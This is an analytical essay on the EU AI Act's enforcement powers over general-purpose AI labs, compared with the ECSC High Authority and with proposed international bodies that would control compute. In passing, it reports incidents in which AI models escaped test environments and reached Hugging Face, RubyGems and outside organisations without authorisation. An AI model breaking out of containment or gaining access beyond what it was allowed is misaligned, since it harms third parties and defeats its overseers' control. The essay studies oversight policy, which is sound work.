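General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into products such as chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risks", which could affect European society as a whole. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, explains that the AI Act presumes such risks if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model does not pose these risks. The Commission can also classify a model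 as posing systemic risks on its own initiative.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so a lab does not have to deal with 27 national regulators about them. The AI Office, part of the Commission, does most of the Commission's work on these models.

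The Act does not cover AI for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the European Commission, general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 will not fall under it until 2 August 2027.

### From a request for documents to a withdrawn model

An inquiry will usually start with a request for documents. *Article 91* of the amended Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission request the records that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Before sending it, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which may settle the matter informally.

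*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, but it does not need their consent.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company may have to give the European Commission, on request, access to everything its own employees can use, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because the company might otherwise work out what the tests were and prepare the model for them.

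The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before it appoints them, it must consider their links to the company, including any contracts in the previous 12 months, and the company can object to its choice. The experts test the model, and the Commission decides what to do about the results. The Court accepted a similar division of work between the High Authority and its private scrap auditors.

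Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to comply with its basic duties as a provider, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. These are formally "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request steps against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawing a model is usually more drastic, yet the article requires only that a request to do so be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

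The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping the model off the market.

### Fines and the company's defence

A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine for each is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

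An AI company has more chance to defend itself than a steel firm had under the High Authority. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file except internal and official papers, but they may not show the confidential parts to their client.

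The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or other step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, and the period pauses while a case is before the Court.

The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, as it had over the High Authority's fines. It can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals risks paying more. If a company refuses to pay, the Commission still seems to need national authorities to collect the money, since its procedural rules refer to member states enforcing payment at its request.

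### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises the story. In a speech in Dublin that day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.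 She had said earlier that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and Reuters carried the news. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings or fined either company.

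The Commission has moved fairly quickly so far. It was reportedly preparing formal investigations four months after its powers began, less time than the High Authority needed to issue its order at Brescia. But asking companies questions is the easiest part of enforcement, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has warned that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act.

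### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to what happened. Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that the July amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but did not change either exemption.

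Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts both incidents beyond the Commission's powers because they happened during tests. This reading fits the structure of the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describing the Act as "product legislation". Its main concepts, such as placing a model on the market, concern what a company supplies to others. The reading also fits the reason for the exemption, since the Act's preamble says the law should support innovation and not undermine research (Future of Life Institute edition).

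The Commission has a broader view. It told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. People familiar with the planned investigations similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

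The Commission already seems to be applying this view. It has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. If a company must report an incident in testing, the Act must apply to at least some tests.

The outcome may depend largely on whether the models were already on the market. The exemption for testing covers only the period before release, so it would not protect a company running new tests on a model it already sold in Europe. If the model was unreleased, the wording of Article 2 favours the company, and the Commission would have to explain how duties that begin with training can coexist with an exemption for development.

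The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might rely on that limit. The companies could reply that they had meant to keep their models isolated and never planned a real-world test. But a model that enters an organisation's systems does the same damage whether or not the company intended to connect the model to the internet. It would be strange to exempt accidental real-world tests but not carefully planned ones.

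OpenAI might also object to a fine because its models entered Hugging Face before 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission could still ask whether OpenAI's safeguards remained inadequate after that date.

### How the powers compare with the High Authority's

The table compares the High Authority's powers with those the Commission has over general-purpose AI models.

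| | High Authority | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whatever its work required | Providers' records and whatever it needs to assess compliance |
| Inspection | Visits to firms, with the powers of national tax officials | Access to the model, but no power to enter premises |
| Maximum fine for withholding information | 1% of annual coal and steel turnover, plus daily penalty payments | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
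| Investment | Compulsory declarations and mostly non-binding opinions | Notice of the largest models, but no review of spending |
| Output | Quotas in a manifest crisis, with the Council's consent | No quotas, but it can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
| Income | Its own levy | The EU budget |

The Commission's fines are better suited than the High Authority's to dealing with a firm that has something to hide. An AI lab faces the same maximum fine for withholding information as for breaking the Act's other rules, so it cannot count on a lower fine if it refuses to answer. But Article 101 mentions daily penalty payments only in passing and does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them on model providers. A lab that had paid one fine could therefore keep refusing at no extra cost until the Commission took further action.

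Inspectors have more power over products than over the models inside them. The July amendments gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call in the police. The AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

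Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that any coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file, and only the Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision to inspect is lawful. The Italian Constitutional Court accepted a similar arrangement in San Michele's case.

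Governments softened these powers while negotiating the amendments. An early compromise would have required the AI Office to open an investigation whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the next version only allowed it to do so, and the final law kept that change.

An inspection may also reveal less at an AI lab than at a steelworks. If a company trains and tests its models in California, officials who enter its Dublin office may find mainly sales and legal staff. Access to the weights partly makes up for this, because the Commission can study a model without visiting the place where it was developed. But the Commission would need the company's records to learn how a test environment failed or who ignored a warning.

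The Commission also has less control over funding for this work than the High Authority, which had its own levy. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began. The amended Act promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget. The AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but it has no regular income from the industry. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to give the office more money, expertise and political support.

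The Commission has the least power over investment. The Act does not require a lab to declare a planned data centre or wait for an opinion on it. A lab must report a model that passes the computing threshold, which can alert the Commission to a large training run but gives it no power to judge whether the company should spend the money. The Act also does not provide for loans to AI companies, so the Commission lacks the High Authority's other means of influencing investment.

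### Access to the EU market

The High Authority governed firms that produced coal or steel in the six member states. A mine could not leave the Community, and moving a steelworks out would have been enormously expensive. The AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission therefore has power over American and Chinese companies with no laboratory in Europe, but a company can avoid future duties by keeping a model out of the EU.

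Suppose a lab has worldwide sales of €30 billion a year, including €6 billion in the EU. The maximum fine would be €900 million, or 15% of its annual EU sales. The lab would probably rather pay that once than lose the whole market. An order to withdraw its main model could threaten most of the €6 billion, so it gives the Commission more leverage than the fine does. It would also harm European customers, who would lose a product that their competitors elsewhere could still use.

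Withdrawing a model works best when the danger comes from how customers use it. It would do much less about an agent that escapes during a test. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that a company ordered to withdraw one model could reply that it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit thought regulators should make clear which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems.

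An American lab could also keep its most capable model for its own use and never sell it in Europe. The Commission might then have no market access to withdraw, and it is unclear how far its other powers would apply. If the model entered the systems of a company in the EU during a test, the developers, the computers and the model could all be in the United States. To stop the next test, the Commission would need the lab's cooperation or help from the American government.

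## What an international body with direct powers over AI labs could do

The European Commission may be unable to stop an American lab from testing a model it never sells in Europe. An international body that included the United States could have a better chance, depending on whether its rules bound states, which would then regulate their own labs, or let it give orders to labs directly. A detailed draft treaty from 2025 would bind states. A proposal from 2026 borrows the High Authority's structure and would put most of the computers that labs need under one organisation.

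### A draft treaty that binds states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The two countries would form an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work.

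The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risks. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Labs could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on the scale of the leading models.

Under these rules, a company is only an "entity" within a state's jurisdiction, and each government promises not to let such entities exceed the limits. Each government must also report its companies' medium-sized training runs in advance, with all the code and training data. If a lab in California trained a banned model, the United States would have broken the agreement, and the other members would respond with diplomacy and then sanctions. The articles on training set no fine for the lab. Congress would probably have to pass a law to bind the lab, as it did in 1998 to make American companies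 comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Foreign officials would still have a lot of contact with companies. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the training site and approve each medium-sized run in writing, so a Chinese official could stop an American lab's run by refusing to sign. The technical body could reject a run if its staff did not get enough access to the data, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. These powers come close to direct ones, although it is unclear whether a pause order would go to the lab or its government.

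The rules on chips support the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need about two years to reach 10^24, so a company could not realistically do a banned run on a cluster small enough to be kept outside the declared sites.

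### A central body that controls the computers

The 2026 proposal would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), where "compute" means computing power. The IOCCR would start with a strong executive modelled on the High Authority, so it could act quickly. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms and could check some of its decisions, and a parliament could dismiss the executive.

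The IOCCR would gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI in a few secure sites. Labs could do research above a certain scale only in facilities it supervised. It would respond to violations in stages, first restricting access to the most advanced models, then cutting off access to all advanced models, and finally reducing access to computing power in general.

This would give the IOCCR more control than the High Authority had. The High Authority made no steel, and firms decided what to build. The IOCCR would develop advanced models, so it would be the industry's main producer as well as its regulator. It could punish a lab by switching off the lab's computers rather than collecting a fine. But the outline of the proposal includes no court where the lab could appeal.

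A body modeled more closely on the High Authority would leave the labs in business and give them orders. Neither proposal works this out in detail, but each of the High Authority's powers over firms can be applied to a lab.

### Reports and inspections

The body could begin by requiring labs to file something like the levy return. Each month a lab would declare how much computing it had done at each site, how much of this was for training, and which runs had passed a set threshold. The body could check the declaration against the lab's chips and electricity bills, much as the High Authority used electricity consumption to check declarations of scrap.

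For instance, 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. A lab that had such a cluster but declared only 10^24 operations of training for that period would have to explain the other nine-tenths. It might truthfully answer that it had used the chips to serve customers. Scher and colleagues do not think remote checks are reliable enough yet to test such answers, so they would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

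Labs would also have to report incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment. If every incident were an offence, Lagrange's objection to making steel firms declare their own hidden discounts would apply here too. The body would probably get fuller reports if it fined labs for concealing incidents but usually not for having them. However, it could hardly promise immunity to a reckless lab, and a lab might not know in advance how the body would judge its conduct.

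A leak could hurt a lab much more than it would have hurt a steel firm. A competitor that learned a steelworks' costs still had to build a steelworks, whereas one that obtained a model's weights could run the model. To limit this risk, the draft treaty would let officials examine code and data only under supervision, require the site to log their access, and bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices away.

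Inspectors would also face the problem from Brescia, because some of the largest AI developers have other businesses, such as advertising or cloud computing. A company could record a training run as work for a cloud customer, and inspectors who saw only the AI division's accounts would miss it. The draft treaty relies partly on governments trying to keep AI chips out of buildings that house other computers. Inspectors could check this physical separation more easily than a division between two sets of accounts, but it would be expensive for a company whose ordinary services use AI chips and other computers in the same building.

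### Opinions on data centres

Under a version of Article 54, a lab might have to declare any data centre expected to cost more than $1 billion three months before signing the first contracts. The body would then know where large training runs could take place in a year or two. It could publish an opinion on the project, but the lab could ignore it.

The High Authority thought its loans worked better than its opinions, but in 1958 new loans could cover less than 4% of planned investment. An AI body would have to lend one lab $2 billion to finance even 4% of a $50 billion data-centre programme, and a lab with willing investors might not want the loan.

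Control over chips would give the body more power over labs than control over loans. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas goods covered by the main nuclear export rules have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. If chipmakers could deliver only to approved sites, a lab that received an adverse opinion could build its site but get no chips for it. Scher and colleagues go part of the way by requiring the technical body to approve every planned transfer of AI chips.

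An opinion that denied a lab chips would in effect be a decision, and the lab would need a right to challenge it. The Saarland tube maker could not have its adverse opinion annulled, because it was still free to build, but a lab without chips would not have the same freedom. The body's mistakes would also matter more. When the High Authority wrongly encouraged coal mines to expand in 1958, a firm could protect itself by ignoring the advice, which a lab denied chips could not do.

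### Fines and the cost of delay

If the body used the High Authority's penalties for withholding information, a lab with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to 1% of that, or $500 million. It could also face penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $6.8 million, a day.

These sums are large, but the lab might lose more by cooperating, because the records could reveal a problem that led the body to delay a new model. The table compares the sales lost in such a delay with the most the lab could owe for withholding the records for the same period. It assumes that the model would bring in $10 billion a year (about $27 million a day), a fifth of the lab's turnover.

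| Length of delay or refusal | Maximum fine and daily payments | Sales lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $568 million | $274 million |
| 25 days | $671 million | $685 million |
| 60 days | $911 million | $1.64 billion |
| 180 days | $1.73 billion | $4.93 billion |

The lab loses less by handing over the records if doing so would delay the model only briefly. If the delay would last about 25 days or more, the lab saves money by refusing, and it saves more with each extra day. The daily payment is at most 5% of the lab's daily turnover, while the model brings in 20%. The payment would outweigh the daily gain from refusing only if the delayed product accounted for less than 5% of turnover.

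Lost sales are a rough measure of the damage. They could overstate it, because the lab would save the cost of running the model and some customers would wait for it. They could also understate it, because a competitor might release a similar model first and keep the customers for years. A fine at the AI Act's maximum of 3%, or $1.5 billion, would equal about 55 days of the model's sales, so it would deter a lab for longer but not indefinitely.

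The body would also have to decide which turnover to base fines on. The High Authority counted only turnover from coal and steel. A conglomerate with $400 billion in sales, including $10 billion from AI, would face a 1% fine of $100 million if only AI sales counted and $4 billion if all sales did. Counting only AI sales would also miss the value of a model the company used internally but never sold.

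For a forbidden training run, the treaty's rule on investment might work better. A steel firm that spent outside money on a project despite a binding opinion against doing so could be fined up to the amount it spent. Under the same rule, a lab that spent $2 billion on a forbidden run could be fined up to another $2 billion. That could deter a speculative project, but a lab that expected to earn $10 billion from the model might still go ahead.

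### What the body would gain by dealing with labs itself

Under the draft treaty, the United States would report its own labs' training runs to a body it shared with China. The US government might hesitate to report a run by a lab that its armed forces relied on. If the lab also had to report directly, the body could compare the two accounts and investigate any differences. A government could still pressure a lab to stay silent, but the lab would then risk a penalty.

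Direct orders would also save time. A High Authority decision bound a firm as soon as it received the decision. Under a treaty that binds only states, each government may have to pass a law before its labs are bound, and a lab could lobby against the law or challenge it in that country's courts.

There are few enough companies for direct powers over them to be practical. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, as long as progress continues to depend on huge amounts of computing power. The High Authority sent its first request for production figures to more than 1,000 mines and steel firms. A body with a few hundred staff could assign a whole team to each lab, which the High Authority could not have done for each steelworks.

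A levy would give the body its own income. At 0.3%, the High Authority's opening rate, a lab with $50 billion in turnover would pay $150 million a year, and ten such labs would pay $1.5 billion. This is only a rough equivalent, because the High Authority charged its levy on average product values. Scher and colleagues would instead fund the coalition from contributions by the members of the Executive Council. The council would have only two members at first, so either could cripple the budget by refusing to pay. A levy would reduce that danger, although the High Authority's experience suggests that governments would still try to influence the rate.

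### The US order of June 2026

An international body could order an AI lab to withdraw a model, as a national government has already done. On 12 June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

The order did not mention most of those customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had put the models under export controls that applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the controls covered even the company's own foreign employees. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to cut off everyone.

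The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

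The government had a weak legal case. It had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a lab exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. The user receives an answer but not the model's weights or code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

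Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on a very large number of its answers. The essay compares this with software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules still do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

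Critics objected to the procedure as much as to the law. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the order as an arbitrary licensing system that took effect only after a release, and said the government's poor relations with Anthropic made the government's motives hard to judge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but on the basis of an outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

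A lab might have been better off under the High Authority's rules, which required the Authority to give reasons for every decision and let a court suspend or annul its decisions.

Even so, the American order was much more effective than a fine. Losing its new model for 18 days would cost the lab in the earlier example about $490 million in sales, almost as much as the maximum fine for withholding information, and the government would not have to collect anything.

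The government has other ways to control releases. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Yet under a clause in an executive order that month, nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers that clause the order's most important provision. In July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A law could give the government's control over releases a firmer legal basis, but that control would still be American rather than international.

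An international body could not simply take over the US government's authority over AI models. If the body ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model and the company refused, the body would need American officials to enforce the order. The Commerce Department could still block a model that the body had approved.

### Where the body would still need governments

The US order would also have obstructed an international inspection. A French or Chinese inspector is a foreign national, so Anthropic could not have let one use Fable 5 in California without an American licence. The legal doubts about ordinary users would not help much if the inspector wanted to see the weights, because access to weights probably counts as releasing the technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. A treaty could exempt inspectors from export controls, but the United States would have to agree to it and keep it in force.

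The Trump administration has not published its framework for reviewing new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists as an open question whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even a lab that wanted to cooperate with an international body might not be allowed to.

Collecting a fine would be similarly difficult. If a lab in San Francisco refused to pay $500 million, the body would have to ask American authorities to seize the money, just as the High Authority relied on Italian procedures against San Michele. The lab could then argue in American courts that the treaty was unconstitutional. San Michele lost that argument, but making it delayed payment. The Italian government had supported the High Authority, whereas an American government that saw the lab as a national asset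 might not support an international body.

The IOCCR is meant to avoid this dependence by holding the computers itself. But those computers would still be in some country, and its government could send in the police. According to the proposal itself, the IOCCR's control over access would become irrelevant if a state kept the hardware on its territory. Members would then have to use remote off-switches or, as a last resort, attack the site.

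Direct powers would also not cover labs in countries that had not joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The IOCCR could start with a few European states, perhaps only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and add others later, but it could give orders to few of the leading labs until the United States or China joined.

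Direct power would let the body regulate member states' labs more closely, with better information and less delay. It would not by itself bring in more countries. It would help most where governments were broadly willing to cooperate but slow or selective about passing on the body's orders.

### The danger of concentrating power

A body that could inspect and stop every leading lab might itself become dangerous. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists "concentration and abuse of power" and less innovation among the possible downsides of centralising AI development. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The essay still tentatively favours an international project, though it raises concerns about bureaucracy and poor decisions.

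Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI began to improve itself very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone having planned it. This would be a much greater danger with the IOCCR than with a body that only regulated labs. A regulator that abused its powers could damage companies, but it would not control the world's most capable models. The IOCCR proposal would forbid the body to use advanced AI except for limited purposes, such as developing safe models and defences, but someone would still have to enforce that rule.

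A court could do part of this. The Italian Constitutional Court accepted the High Authority's power to fine firms partly because they could appeal to independent judges, and a similar court could require an AI body to give reasons and show its evidence. But the court might work too slowly. The Brescia case took ten months from appeal to judgment, and a lab that won after that long could already have lost its market. The court would need the power to suspend an order quickly, which the Commerce Department's critics would presumably have wanted in June.

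Narrow scope is harder to guarantee in AI than it was in steel. A fixed list of products like the High Authority's would not suit AI, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The High Authority started work 27 months after Schuman's proposal. At the estimated rate, the computing power needed would fall almost twelvefold in that time, so a threshold agreed when the body was proposed could be badly out of date by the time it started work.

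Someone must therefore be able to lower the threshold, and each time they do, the body gains power over more research. The IOCCR's scope would expand in this way as algorithms improved. The draft treaty has a better safeguard. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

A parliament could dismiss the body's leaders, as the Assembly could dismiss the High Authority, but the Assembly's members all came from democracies. If China were a member, some delegates would probably vote as their government told them to, so dismissal would depend largely on bargaining between states. Dismissing the leaders would also be a drastic response to a single bad order against one lab.

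The IOCCR's most distinctive safeguard is that states would keep the power to halt AI development. A large minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off computers even if the IOCCR objected. The proposal compares its division of power with the High Authority's Council, but two of the six governments on the Council could not have closed all the Community's steelworks. The ministers could mostly only withhold consent from new measures, as they did with coal quotas in 1959.

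This would make it difficult for the IOCCR's leaders to seize power, but it would also let six states stop useful work to win concessions on something else. The United States might refuse to join on those terms. The proposal's final check, a military strike on the data centres by a single state, is worse. Only a few countries could carry one out, and the threat could start the kind of conflict the organisation is supposed to prevent.

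Scher and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and monitor researchers, and suggest limiting those powers and sharing control between countries. But they argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. Their design would leave most decisions to two governments, so it would not spread power very widely. The two governments would at least have to agree, whereas the Commerce Department acted alone in June when it withdrew two models worldwide.
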